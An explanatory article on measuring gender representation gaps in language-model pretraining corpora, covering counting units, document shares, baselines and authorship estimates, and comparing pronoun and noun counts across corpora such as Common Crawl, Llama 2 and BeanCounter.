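# How Often Women and Men Are Mentioned in the Text Used to Train Language Models

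## What pretraining corpora contain and what a representation gap is

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a large collection of text, the pretraining corpus, which can run to trillions of words and comes mostly from web pages. In most counts, these corpora mention men more often than women. This difference in frequency is a representation gap. Its size depends on the kind of text, the language and the words counted, and a few counts show nearly equal mentions or more mentions of women.

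### How a model learns from text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the token that actually follows more probable.

The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. As Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, explains, a model flexible enough to represent any function would keep the total penalty lowest by copying the frequencies in its corpus:

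probability of a token after a context = (times the token follows that context) ÷ (times the context occurs)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the words "the surgeon said that" occur 1,000 times in a corpus, followed by "he" 800 times and "she" 200 times. If a model gives "he" probability p and "she" probability 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8. With natural logarithms, the penalty there is about 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each word a probability of 0.5. This calculation does not depend on whether four in five surgeons are actually men.

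Real models follow this rule only in part. Izzo compared the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, with the exact frequencies in their training text. The match was almost perfect on about 20% of the test contexts, and larger models generally came closer. (The test set deliberately mixed rare and common strings of various lengths, so the 20% is not a share of ordinary text.) The predictions and the corpus differed widely on many other contexts, and the match was particularly poor for frequent contexts that can continue in many ways. A phrase that a pronoun might follow could easily be one of these, so the ratio in a corpus is a poor predictor of the exact ratio in the output.

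Experiments also provide evidence that how often something is mentioned affects what a model learns. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models from scratch and tested them throughout training on questions such as which of two countries is larger. Early on, the models tended to pick the country they had seen more often, which favors France over Brazil even though Brazil is about fifteen times the size. Later they picked by position in the question. They learned to compare correctly last, and only if the training text contained enough examples of the task. When the researchers resampled the text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early preference for familiar names became much weaker, which is good evidence that the frequencies caused it. Without resampling, the preference weakened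 during training but never fully disappeared. The same phases appeared in the same order in open models of up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase appeared in every task.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also answer questions more accurately about entities that their training text mentions more often. *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone did not fully explain which facts a model learned. For the more common facts, correct answers were associated with a somewhat larger share of mentions by name, as opposed to "he" or a description. This finding matters for anyone who counts pronouns. All these experiments concern entities such as countries, films and named people. They make it reasonable to expect that the balance of references to women and men matters too, but only direct tests can show whether it does.

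### What goes into a corpus

The usual sources of pretraining text are well known. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists web pages from Common Crawl (a nonprofit that archives billions of them), computer code from GitHub, digitized books, academic papers and Wikipedia. But Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) complain in *Dolma* that commercial developers rarely give details of their training data, and that even models anyone can download often come without it. Researchers who want to measure what the text contains therefore rely on a few projects that publish all of their data.

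One of them is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the models' pretraining corpus, the Dolma 3 Mix, which holds 5.93 trillion tokens. The table compares its make-up with that of the institute's older Dolma corpus, whose shares were calculated from the published token counts.

| Ingredient | Dolma 3 Mix (2025) | Dolma (2024) |
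|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Academic documents | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Code | 6.9% | 13.4% |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.6% | no separate source |
| Papers with mathematical typesetting | 0.9% | no separate source |
| Forum posts (Reddit) | no separate source | 2.9% |
| Books (Project Gutenberg) | no separate source | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Neither corpus lists news as a separate source. Any news they contain comes from the web pages, as forum threads now do in the newer corpus. Wikipedia supplies roughly one token in 2,400 of the Dolma 3 Mix, so even a very wide gap in Wikipedia can hardly change the overall count in such a corpus, whereas a slight gap in the web pages can.

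*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares the Olmo 3 mix with three other open mixes. Olmo 3 has the smallest share of general web pages of the four, and code makes up between 0% and 12% of the other three.

The "web pages" here are only a selected part of the web. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and removed spam, adult sites, pages of extreme length and anything their software did not recognize as English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion. They then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and drew more heavily on some topics and on the better grades. Any of these steps could shift the balance between women and men, because topics differ in whom they mention, so counts from the raw crawl may not hold for the finished mix.

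Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then adjusts the model using example answers, preferences and rewards, with far less text than pretraining. It too can change how a model writes about women and men, and counts from the pretraining corpus do not measure that change.

### A gap is not a stereotype

A representation gap is a difference in how often a text mentions men and women, regardless of what it says about them. Stereotyping means linking one gender to particular roles or traits. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with an example. If a corpus mentions five male doctors and one female doctor, it has a gap, with a male-to-female ratio of 5:1, but no stereotype, because women and men appear in the same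 role. If it instead mentions five male doctors and five female nurses, it has no gap but does stereotype, because it links each gender to a different occupation.

A developer could therefore even out the number of references and leave every stereotype in place. In a model, though, the two are harder to separate. A next-word predictor that fitted the five-to-one corpus exactly would make a doctor male five times in six, and a reader who saw only its stories about doctors might fairly call that a stereotype. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) describes a cycle in which underrepresentation of a group can both produce stereotypes and result from them. This is a reason to measure both and keep the results separate.

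Derner and colleagues also define unequal frequency relative to each gender's share of the population. A count alone doesn't include that comparison. For example, a corpus of reports on a men's football league would mention men far more often than women, even if every report were accurate.

### How languages mark gender

The number of gendered words there are to count in a text depends on its language. Psychologists and linguists commonly distinguish three types of language. *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* (Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser, 2016) describes them with examples.

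In Spanish, French and German, every noun has a grammatical gender, even nouns for things. In Spanish, a table (*la mesa*) is feminine and a car (*el coche*) is masculine. Nouns for people usually match the person's gender, so a male teacher is a *profesor* and a female teacher is a *profesora*. In English and Swedish, most nouns for people are neutral, like "neighbor" or "student", and gender shows mainly in pronouns. In Finnish and Turkish, even the pronouns are neutral, so Finnish *hän* and Turkish *o* can each mean "he" or "she".

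"The teacher said she was tired" has one gendered word in English. The Spanish version, *La profesora dijo que estaba cansada*, has three (the article, the noun and the adjective) but no pronoun. The Finnish version, *Opettaja sanoi, että hän oli väsynyt*, has none, so a reader cannot tell whether the teacher is a woman. Someone who counted only the equivalents of "he" and "she" would miss the teacher's gender in Spanish and find no gendered pronoun to count in Finnish.

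The boundaries between these groups of languages are not sharp. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) uses five groups instead, with Norwegian and Dutch between Spanish and English, and Basque close to the genderless end. Most languages, including Finnish and Turkish, seem to have words such as "woman" and "father". *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses lists of words for people and relatives to compare 55 languages.

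Muller and colleagues also warn against inferring a person's gender from a word's grammatical gender. German *Mädchen* ("girl") is neuter, French *personne* ("person") is feminine whoever the person is, and Spanish *los profesores* ("the teachers"), a masculine plural, may include women. Word counts are even less direct evidence of how people understand their own gender.

### Whether a gap is a harm

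Much of the concern about these gaps rests on a distinction between two kinds of harm, which *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits to Barocas and colleagues. An allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives people of an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan. A representational harm affects a group's standing in society by shaping what people believe about the group. An image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men is a typical example. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) starts from Su Lin Blodgett's widely used definition, which covers any system that demeans some groups, puts them in a worse light, or "fails to recognize their existence altogether".

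Derner and colleagues apply this idea to training data. They argue that if a corpus systematically over-represents one gender, usually men, models may come to ignore the existence and perspectives of the others, "reinforcing the invisibility of underrepresented genders and normalizing a skewed worldview". *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) also counts unequal visibility as a representational harm, and cites the view that people who do not see themselves represented conclude that they do not belong. Some support comes from psychology. Sczesny and colleagues describe a mock job interview in which women reported a weaker sense of belonging when the wording used only "he" than when it used "he or she" or "one". But those women encountered the wording directly, in a situation that concerned them, which is very different from a shortage of female references spread over billions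 of documents.

Muller and colleagues raise a more practical worry, that a system trained on unbalanced data may work less well for one gender. If it translates sentences with feminine nouns worse than sentences with masculine ones, its users may miss or misunderstand information. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of visibility, and anyone can check it by comparing error rates.

The doubt about frequency comes from researchers who take representational harm seriously. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as giving something less emphasis than it would have in a better alternative. Anyone who alleges erasure has to describe that alternative, the knowledge the text should reflect, and the unjust social pattern the text helps to reproduce. For example, leaving people's nationalities out of a summary is not erasure if the original article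 never gave them.

Liu and colleagues also criticize a study of "geographic erasure", which compared the probability that a model names a given country after "I am from" with that country's share of the world's English speakers. They say the study gives no reason why the two should match. It could just as well have used each country's share of the model's users.

The same challenge applies to a count of women and men. Equal numbers are a natural target for text about people in general, but they are hard to defend for the minutes of a nineteenth-century parliament, which would be false if they named as many women as men among the speakers. A defender of balance can reply that nobody trains a model to reproduce old minutes, and that developers choose how much of such text to include. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* leans toward this view, since it holds that removing erasure means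 showing a group's actual diversity "independent of statistical presence". More careful counting will not settle whether a corpus should mirror the record or make up for its omissions.

Corvi and colleagues look for the harm in particular outputs that entrench a social hierarchy, such as a statement that some group does not exist. A corpus can underrepresent women without containing any such sentence, and they acknowledge that their scheme would need adapting to handle distributions. Liu and colleagues accept that erasure is sometimes visible only as a pattern across many texts. Chien and Danks, whose account Corvi and colleagues summarize, locate the harm in people's psychological states, including their stress and how they understand their own identity. If they are right, the decisive evidence would have to come from studies of people who read model outputs.

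## Deciding what to count and what to compare it with

Two researchers can count the same pretraining corpus correctly and still disagree about whether it mentions men or women more often. They may have counted different things, added them up differently, divided by different totals or compared the result with different expectations. A published ratio is hard to interpret without an explanation of these choices.

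### Words, names and people

Most counts of English text start from a list of gendered words. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, used nine words for each gender to judge text that language models had produced:

- male: he, him, his, himself, man, men, he's, boy, boys
- female: she, her, hers, herself, woman, women, she's, girl, girls

They labeled a text male if it had more male words than female ones, and neutral if it had neither. Derner and colleagues later applied the same lists to training data, adding up every match in a corpus:

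male-to-female ratio (BOLD words) = G_M ÷ G_F

Here G_M is the number of times any of the male words occurs, and G_F is the number for the female words.

Pronouns dominate a count of gendered words because they are much more common than nouns like "boy" or "woman". This is partly an advantage, since "he" and "she" seldom have other meanings and anyone can repeat the count. But pronoun counts reflect how much of a text is about someone, not how many people it mentions, and the old-fashioned generic "he" can refer to anyone. First-person text may also contain no gendered pronouns. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had versions of Olmo 3 write short narratives about workers whose gender the prompt stated, and 15.9% of the narratives were in the first person with no gendered pronouns.

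Counting person nouns picks up some people whom a count of pronouns misses. Gadhia and colleagues used a much longer list than BOLD's, including family words such as "uncle" and "niece" and titles such as "Mr." and "queen". A longer list also includes more words with other meanings. "Miss" can be a verb and "pop" can be a kind of music, so Gadhia and colleagues describe their totals as an upper bound. The male list also includes "lord", which usually means God in religious text.

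They ran this list over about 2.1 million example exchanges from Olmo 3's post-training and found 2,239,724 male words and 2,412,130 female ones, a ratio of 0.93:1. They also used a classifier to judge the worker's gender wherever a user's message named an occupation. By that measure most occupations were predominantly male, even though the same data contains more female words than male ones. The word count is easier to trust, since a classifier may take an engineer for a man without any evidence in the text.

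The adjectives "male" and "female" can be the most misleading words to count, even though they seem the most explicit. Writers tend to state a gender when they think it unexpected, so "female engineer" may be common where women engineers are rare. Linguists call this markedness. It may explain why "he" words appear in more documents than "she" words in the corpus that *Llama 2* (2023) describes, while "female" appears in more than "male". Counts of both adjectives also include uses that describe animals and electrical plugs.

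Counting names includes people whom a text never calls "he" or "she", such as those in a list of references, but somebody has to infer a gender from each name. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that parents tend to give the names Andrea and Nicola to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany, and that many Chinese names carry no gender association when written in Latin letters. They cite a test that compared the guesses of tools that infer gender or race from names with what nearly 20,000 people reported about themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. The people in that test had written English-language social science articles and were mostly in the United States, so we can learn little from even the lowest rate about names from a web crawl.

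Names that don't clearly indicate gender can distort the count whether a tool labels them or leaves them out. Suppose that 60% of people named Miaoran are women. A tool that labels every Miaoran female will count 40 men as women for every 100 people with that name. Because these errors all go in the same direction, a larger corpus won't cancel them out. Leaving the name out avoids the errors but removes all 100 people. If most of the names left out are Chinese, the count will underrepresent Chinese people and no longer describe the corpus as a whole.

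Counting each different name once also differs from counting people. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of a century of first names in Israel's population registry, in which names with more than 100 bearers covered 91% of the population but made up less than 3% of the names. A tally of distinct names would therefore consist almost entirely of rare ones.

Counting distinct people probably comes closest to what most readers understand by "mentions more men". Software or a human reader must link "Martin Hale", "the doctor" and "he" to the same man, and every wrong link adds a person to the count or removes one. The count also gives someone in a footnote the same weight as the heroine of a novel. Counting whole biographies is simpler, because each has one subject whose gender is often on record. But this count leaves out everyone who appears only in somebody else's biography, and researchers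 disagree about what share of biographies should be about women.

This invented passage shows how much the unit can matter:

> Martin Hale, a local man, opened the clinic in 1962. He ran it himself until his health failed, and then he sold it to two women from Leeds. His daughter Ruth works for them, and she still talks about him.

| Unit | Male | Female | Male-to-female ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
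| Pronouns | 6 (he, himself, his, he, his, him) | 1 (she) | 6:1 |
| Person nouns | 1 (man) | 2 (women, daughter) | 1:2 |
| First names | 1 (Martin) | 1 (Ruth) | 1:1 |
| Distinct people | 1 | 3 | 1:3 |

All of these counts are correct. The passage is mainly about a man, but most of the people in it are women. The BOLD lists give 7:2, or 3.5:1, because they include "man" and "women" but not "daughter". If the passage were an encyclopedia article about Hale, a count of biographies would add one man and no women.

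The ratio can also shift a good deal in real text. In a sample of 1,000 sentence pairs from the European Parliament, Derner and colleagues got 1.39:1 by counting BOLD words in the English versions and 3.98:1 by counting masculine and feminine nouns and pronouns for people in the Spanish versions. The unit alone does not explain the difference, because the language also changed and Spanish uses masculine plurals for mixed groups.

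Pronouns are the natural thing to count when studying which pronoun a model will tend to write, but counting distinct people is better for studying who is represented in the corpus, if the budget allows. In either case, it helps to report pronouns and nouns separately because pronouns dominate a combined total.

### Why "they" is not a count of non-binary people

Counting "they" words alongside "he" and "she" words doesn't show how often non-binary people are mentioned, because most "they" words refer to groups of people or to things. *ROBBIE* (2023) reports that "they" words typically appear in more documents than "he" or "she" words do. It cites figures from Google's PaLM model, where 41% of data points contained "they" words, 30% "he" words and 14% "she" words.

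*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) divides the uses of "they" that refer to people into three kinds. Plural "they" refers to a group and is by far the most common. Generic singular "they" refers to anyone of a certain description, as in "any expert worth their salt". Specific singular "they" refers to one particular person whose gender is unknown or non-binary. On 174 Reddit comments, the best language model tested chose the right kind 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of human annotators.

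Even with perfect sorting, though, we could not count non-binary people. Hartmann deliberately puts a lawyer whose gender the reader doesn't know in the same category as the philosopher Judith Butler, for whom "they" reflects a non-binary gender. Hartmann also left out comments that remained fully ambiguous, and a real corpus will contain some.

Counts of newer pronouns can be misleading because the same strings have other uses. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, searched the English Wikipedia of March 2021 and found "xe" about 4,500 times, "ze" 7,400 times and "ey" 2,900 times, against 4.9 million uses of "they". They found that "xe" was mostly the name of an organization and "ze" mostly a Polish word.

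Pronouns also do not match genders one to one. Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people, of whom 84% used "they", 26% "she" and 16% "he". Nearly a third used more than one set. Because the sample is tiny and everyone in it was familiar with AI, the percentages are a poor guide to non-binary people in general. But they are enough to show that some people referred to as "he" or "she" in a corpus are neither men nor women.

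Searching for words such as "non-binary" or "transgender" avoids this confusion, but it finds discussions of the topic more than mentions of people. If a text refers to a transgender woman simply as "she", the count already includes her among women.

A two-way count leaves out non-binary people or files them under the wrong gender. It also leaves out everyone whose gender the text never gives, such as "the surgeon", "a neighbor", or the "I" of a diary. These people may well outnumber the women and men counted, in which case a ratio of 1:1 describes only a small part of the text. Reporting the unmarked mentions would show how large that part is, as long as the report doesn't label them "non-binary". Dev and colleagues object even to putting all non-binary people in a single third category, because their genders are not all alike.

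### Every occurrence or document share

After choosing a list of words, a researcher can count every occurrence or calculate the document share, which is the percentage of documents that contain at least one word from the list.

Counting occurrences is closer to what happens in training, where a novel that uses "she" 5,000 times gives the model 5,000 examples of the word, but a few long documents can dominate the total. Document share prevents this by counting each document at most once. However, a single "she" in a long article about men then counts as much as a woman's whole memoir.

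Take five invented documents:

| Document | "He" words | "She" words |
|---|---|---|
| Football report | 3 | 0 |
| Company notice | 2 | 0 |
| Court report | 4 | 1 |
| Recipe | 0 | 1 |
| Story about two sisters | 1 | 29 |
| **Occurrences** | **10** | **31** |
| **Document share** | **80%** | **60%** |

"She" words occur about three times as often as "he" words, but "he" words appear in more documents (four, compared with three for "she" words). Labeling each document by whichever group of words is more common in it, as Dhamala and colleagues did with model output, gives three male documents and two female ones. Without the story, the ratio of "he" words to "she" words would be 9:2.

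Document share also depends on how the text is divided into documents. Suppose the story enters the corpus as ten separate pages, each with at least one "she" word, and the story's only "he" word is on one of those pages. The corpus now has 14 documents. "She" words appear in 12 of them (86%) and "he" words in four (29%), even though the text is the same.

Very long documents have the opposite effect, because nearly every full-length book contains both "he" and "she". In a collection of books, the share of documents containing each word will approach 100% and the gap will almost vanish, even if the books use one word far more than the other. Document share is therefore a poor measure for books and a more useful one for web pages, which are mostly short. Where the two tallies disagree, it is worth checking which documents are responsible before relying on either.

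### What to divide by

Unlike a male-to-female ratio, a percentage depends on a chosen total, which readers can easily overlook. In the Llama 2 corpus, "female" appears in 50.0% of the documents that have at least one term for gender or sex, and "she" words appear in 28.45% of the documents that have a pronoun from the "he", "she" or "they" groups. The first set of documents is 5.91% of the corpus and the second is 75.23%, so "female" appears in about 3% of all documents and "she" words in about 21%.

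Rates per million words allow comparisons between corpora of different sizes, but adding text that mentions nobody lowers them. Suppose a corpus has 6,000 "he" words and 3,000 "she" words per million, and its developers double its size by adding computer code without pronouns. The rates fall to 3,000 and 1,500. The difference between them halves but the ratio stays 2:1, so a developer could report a smaller gap without changing any of the text about women or men.

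The same result can also sound larger or smaller depending on how it is expressed. In the post-training data that Gadhia and colleagues counted, female words outnumber male words by 7.7%. As shares of all the gendered words, the figures are 51.9% female and 48.1% male, a difference of less than four percentage points.

Adding up the counts for the whole corpus before computing the ratio avoids dividing by zero. Computing a ratio for each document and averaging the results fails if any document has no female words, like the football report and the company notice above, because its ratio would have a zero denominator.

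### What to compare the count with

A count is evidence of under-representation only when compared with an expected balance, called the baseline. Suppose a corpus mentions 1,000 engineers whose gender is clear, and 300 of them are women. Dividing women's share in the corpus (30%) by their share in the baseline gives a number below 1 if the corpus has fewer women than expected and above 1 if it has more. The percentages in this table are invented.

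| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Corpus ÷ baseline | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50% | 0.60 | Text should mention women and men equally, whatever its subject |
| Population | 51% | 0.59 | Everyone has an equal claim to mention, and we know whose population to use |
| Workforce | 15% | 2.00 | Employment in a given place and year is a fair guide to the text |
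| People with a documented public record | 6% | 5.00 | The people who kept the records chose fairly |

Women are under-represented by the first two baselines and heavily over-represented by the other two, and the count itself is the same throughout.

A baseline of equal numbers of women and men needs no outside data. For text about people in general, it is nearly the same as the population baseline that Derner and colleagues prefer. The two baselines can differ when a corpus concerns a particular place, period or age group, such as an army town or the very old. Neither accounts for subject matter, so even accurate reports on a men's football league would mention too few women by either baseline.

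A workforce baseline does account for subject matter, and official statistics make it seem precise. Gadhia and colleagues used 2025 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 15 occupations, but they had to match everyday job titles to official categories. "Entrepreneur" became "managers, all other", and "teacher" became everyone who works in education, training and libraries. The statistics cover one country in one year and include only two genders. Gadhia and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not a target for models, which seems right because a corpus that matched the workforce perfectly would still pass on any unfairness that had kept women out of a job.

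The public record is the narrowest baseline. Comparing a corpus with it shows whether the corpus mentions fewer women than its authors could have written about from the available sources, such as obituaries, prize lists and press coverage. This suits an encyclopedia whose editors want to know if they are adding a bias of their own. It is a poor way to judge the overall balance, because women whom earlier journalists and archivists ignored are missing from the baseline too, which makes the corpus look fair.

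The figures don't show which of these baselines to use, and whoever picks one has to justify it, as Liu and colleagues insist. A researcher can report the raw count first and then compare it with two baselines. If women fall short of both, the finding holds whichever baseline the reader prefers. If the baselines lead to different conclusions, as they do for the invented engineers, the reader can at least see that the dispute is about which standard to use.

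### Who writes the text

The gender of the people mentioned in a text can differ from that of its author, as when a woman writes a biography of Napoleon. Kuntz and Silva (2023), in *Who Authors the Internet?*, estimated that women wrote 26.5% of the training text of GPT-3, the OpenAI model from 2020. This figure is about authorship, so citing it as the share of mentions that refer to women would be wrong.

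OpenAI had disclosed the model's main data sources and how heavily each was weighted in training, but little about what they contained. Kuntz and Silva therefore looked for a stand-in for each source's authors.

| Source | Weight in training | Estimated share by women | Stand-in for the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 60% | 19% | Average for patent owners, Wikipedia editors and news reporters |
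| Pages linked from Reddit | 22% | 31% | Reddit users |
| Two collections of books | 16% | 50% | Authors of recently published books |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 9% | Wikipedia editors |

Multiplying each share by its weight and adding the results gives the estimate (the weights add up to 101% because of rounding):

0.60 × 19 + 0.22 × 31 + 0.16 × 50 + 0.03 × 9 ≈ 26.5

The Reddit figure is the oddest of the four because it describes the people who use the site where the links appeared, not the people who wrote the linked pages. The figure for books is a guess, since OpenAI never identified the collections. The figure for Wikipedia's editors dates from 2011.

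Most of the estimate's uncertainty comes from Common Crawl, because it is weighted so heavily. Kuntz and Silva chose patents, Wikipedia and news because these were prominent among the 25 largest websites in C4, a cleaned snapshot of Common Crawl that other researchers had analyzed. But those 25 sites supply only about 1% of C4. It is not known who wrote the other 99%, and Kuntz and Silva note that blogs, for example, would tend to raise the female share. They acknowledge these limits, writing of "vaguely educated guesses" about what the sources contain. Like Soldaini and colleagues, they blame developers for disclosing too little.

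Changing the guesses can change the total considerably. Each percentage point on the Common Crawl figure moves the total by 0.6 points. For news reporters, Kuntz and Silva used an international survey that found 36% were women, but they also cite American surveys that found 27% and 46%. Using those instead would put the total at about 25% or 29%. With the other three figures unchanged, the total would be 39% if women wrote 40% of the Common Crawl text, and would reach one half only if they wrote about 58% of it. It is therefore fairly plausible that men wrote most of GPT-3's training text, but the evidence doesn't support a figure nearly as exact as 26.5%.

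## Measuring web crawls and the mixes developers train on

In English web text, the largest part of most pretraining corpora, "he" words appear in about twice as many documents as "she" words. Some other counts of web text are nearly even, though, and "female" is more widespread than "male".

### Pronouns in four sources

*ROBBIE*, a paper by researchers at Meta, has the most useful comparison of web text with other material. For each of four English datasets, they calculated the shares of documents that contain "he" words ("he", "him", "his", "himself"), "she" words ("she", "her", "hers", "herself") and "they" words.

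| Source | Documents | "He" words | "She" words | "They" words | Male-to-female ratio (documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 641.9 million | 47.9% | 26.6% | 71.0% | 1.80:1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 16.6 million | 52.5% | 23.6% | 65.2% | 2.22:1 |
| English Wikipedia | 5.9 million | 39.5% | 14.4% | 33.9% | 2.75:1 |
| Hacker News | 0.8 million | 27.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% | 3.78:1 |

OpenWebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users linked to. Hacker News is a site where people post and discuss links, mostly about technology. The Common Crawl text is a cleaned version without duplicates, so 1.80:1 is not the ratio for the raw web.

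The caption of the original table gives the female list as "she", "hers", "hers" and "herself". One "hers" is almost certainly a misprint for "her", because the methods appendix includes "her" both in the list and in an example of how the count works. Leaving "her" out of the count would be a serious mistake, because it is the counterpart of both "him" and "his", and the "she" shares would come out too low.

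Hacker News has the widest gap by ratio but the narrowest in percentage points (20 points, compared with 29 in OpenWebText2). Both groups of pronouns are less common there, so a smaller difference produces a larger ratio. Hacker News also hardly affects the total, because Common Crawl supplies 96% of the documents in the table. Pooling all four sources gives a ratio of 1.82:1, almost the same as for Common Crawl alone.

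Men are also mentioned more often than women when every occurrence is counted. *MISGENDERED* (2023), a study of how well models handle pronouns, includes totals for "he" and "she" in three corpora: C4, OpenWebText (an earlier collection of pages linked from Reddit) and the Pile, an open corpus that mixes web pages with books, papers and code. "He" is more frequent in all three, with ratios from about 1.6:1 to 2.9:1.

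*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) reports that about 66% of the different words in the Pile occur together with "he" and 44% with "she". This measure is less direct than the frequency counts and adds little to them, since a more common pronoun has more chances to appear near any given word. The paper warns that Spanish text may inflate the male figure, because *he* is Spanish for "I have".

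That problem is probably much smaller for document shares. In the corpus that *Llama 2* describes, Spanish makes up only 0.13% of documents, which could hardly create a 20-point gap. A count of different words is easier to distort, because even a little Spanish text can add thousands of new words. Other languages can also add to the female count, since "her" is a common word in German and Danish.

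### Which documents a percentage describes

*Llama 2* reports that "he" words appear in 50.73%, and "she" words in 28.45%, of documents that contain at least one of the pronouns counted. Those documents make up 75.23% of the total, so the shares of all documents are 38.2% and 21.4%. The unadjusted percentages are slightly higher than the Common Crawl figures above, but the shares of all documents are well below them. The reason for this difference is hard to trace because Meta describes its sources only as publicly available online data.

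*BeanCounter* (Wang and Levy, 2024) is a corpus of the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, along with attachments such as credit agreements. Its pronoun table follows the layout of the Llama 2 table, so its pronoun shares also need converting.

| Corpus | Documents with any of the pronouns | "He" words: published → all documents | "She" words: published → all documents | Male-to-female ratio (documents) |
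|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 75.23% | 50.73% → 38.2% | 28.45% → 21.4% | 1.78:1 |
| BeanCounter | 68.23% | 48.51% → 33.1% | 29.81% → 20.3% | 1.63:1 |

The conversion doesn't change the ratio, but it matters for comparing the shares themselves, such as checking whether "she" has become more common from one corpus to the next.

If a table does not make clear which documents its percentages are based on, adding up the shares can help. Every document in a group selected for having a "he", "she" or "they" word must count toward at least one of the three shares, so the shares must add up to at least 100%. The Llama 2 shares add up to 166% and the BeanCounter shares to 172%. The shares for Google's PaLM, which *ROBBIE* cites as 30% "he", 14% "she" and 41% "they", add up to only 85%, those for Hacker News to 94% and those for Wikipedia to 88%. These three sets of shares must describe a wider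 set of documents, presumably the whole corpus. A total of 100% or more does not show which documents were counted, because shares of all documents can also exceed 100% if many documents contain more than one kind of pronoun.

PaLM (2022) has a ratio of about 2.1:1, though it could be anywhere from 2.0:1 to 2.3:1 because the underlying figures, 30% and 14%, are rounded. PaLM therefore falls between Common Crawl and OpenWebText2, or close to OpenWebText2.

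The similar ratios for Common Crawl (1.80:1) and Llama 2 (1.78:1) are better treated as related measurements than as independent confirmation. Most of the *ROBBIE* researchers also worked on Llama 2, and the two corpora may well share many web pages.

BeanCounter, which consists of corporate filings, has the narrowest gap of all, possibly in part because of standard legal wording. A contract that says "he or she" counts once for each gender, even if it mentions no actual woman or man, and this brings the shares closer together. The words "masculine" and "feminine" each appear in almost 7% of the filings, compared with well under half a percent of the Llama 2 corpus. This also suggests an effect of legal wording, because many contracts state that masculine words include the feminine, which would explain why both figures are high and nearly equal.

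It also has little bearing on ordinary web corpora. Wang and Levy found that less than 0.1% of their text appears in datasets made from Common Crawl.

### Counts that come out even or favor women

The male majority is clearest in counts of pronouns. In counts of the adjectives "male" and "female", "female" is usually more common. The table shows shares of all documents, converted where they were originally reported on a different base.

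| Source | "Male" | "Female" | Male-to-female ratio (documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2.70% | 3.49% | 0.77:1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 2.24% | 2.69% | 0.83:1 |
| English Wikipedia | 2.50% | 3.75% | 0.67:1 |
| Hacker News | 1.05% | 0.94% | 1.12:1 |
| Llama 2 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.78:1 |
| BeanCounter | 2.1% | 2.5% | 0.85:1 |

"Female" is more common than "male" everywhere except on Hacker News. But both words are much rarer than pronouns. In Common Crawl, about eight times as many documents contain a "she" word as contain "female". A developer who reported only the adjectives would make the corpus seem to favor women, even though counting adjectives and pronouns together would still show a male majority.

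Nouns for people fall in between. Muller and colleagues, whose word lists cover 55 languages, found that female nouns such as "woman" and "mother" make up 0.120% of the words in English Common Crawl text and male nouns 0.115%, a male-to-female ratio of 0.96:1. These are shares of words, not documents, so they aren't directly comparable with the pronoun figures. But the difference in unit probably doesn't fully explain why pronouns skew more male than nouns, because "he" is also well ahead of "she" when researchers count every occurrence.

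The counts can all be right if writers refer to women and men in different ways. If a news story introduces a man as "Smith" and then calls him "he" ten times, it adds ten male pronouns and no male noun. A woman who appears once as "his wife" adds a female noun but no female pronoun, and "his" adds another male pronoun. If men are more often the subject of a text and women more often appear in relation to someone else, male pronouns will outnumber female ones even where the nouns are balanced. This explanation fits the numbers, but word totals alone can't confirm it. That would take a sample of pages in which readers or software had linked every noun and pronoun to a particular person.

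Shopping pages may also add to the count of female nouns, since phrases like "women's shoes" and "gifts for girls" contain these nouns without referring to a particular person. Researchers interested in mentions of actual people should check how many of the nouns come from product categories before taking 0.96:1 as evidence that a corpus mentions women and men about equally often.

### Does the unusual case get marked?

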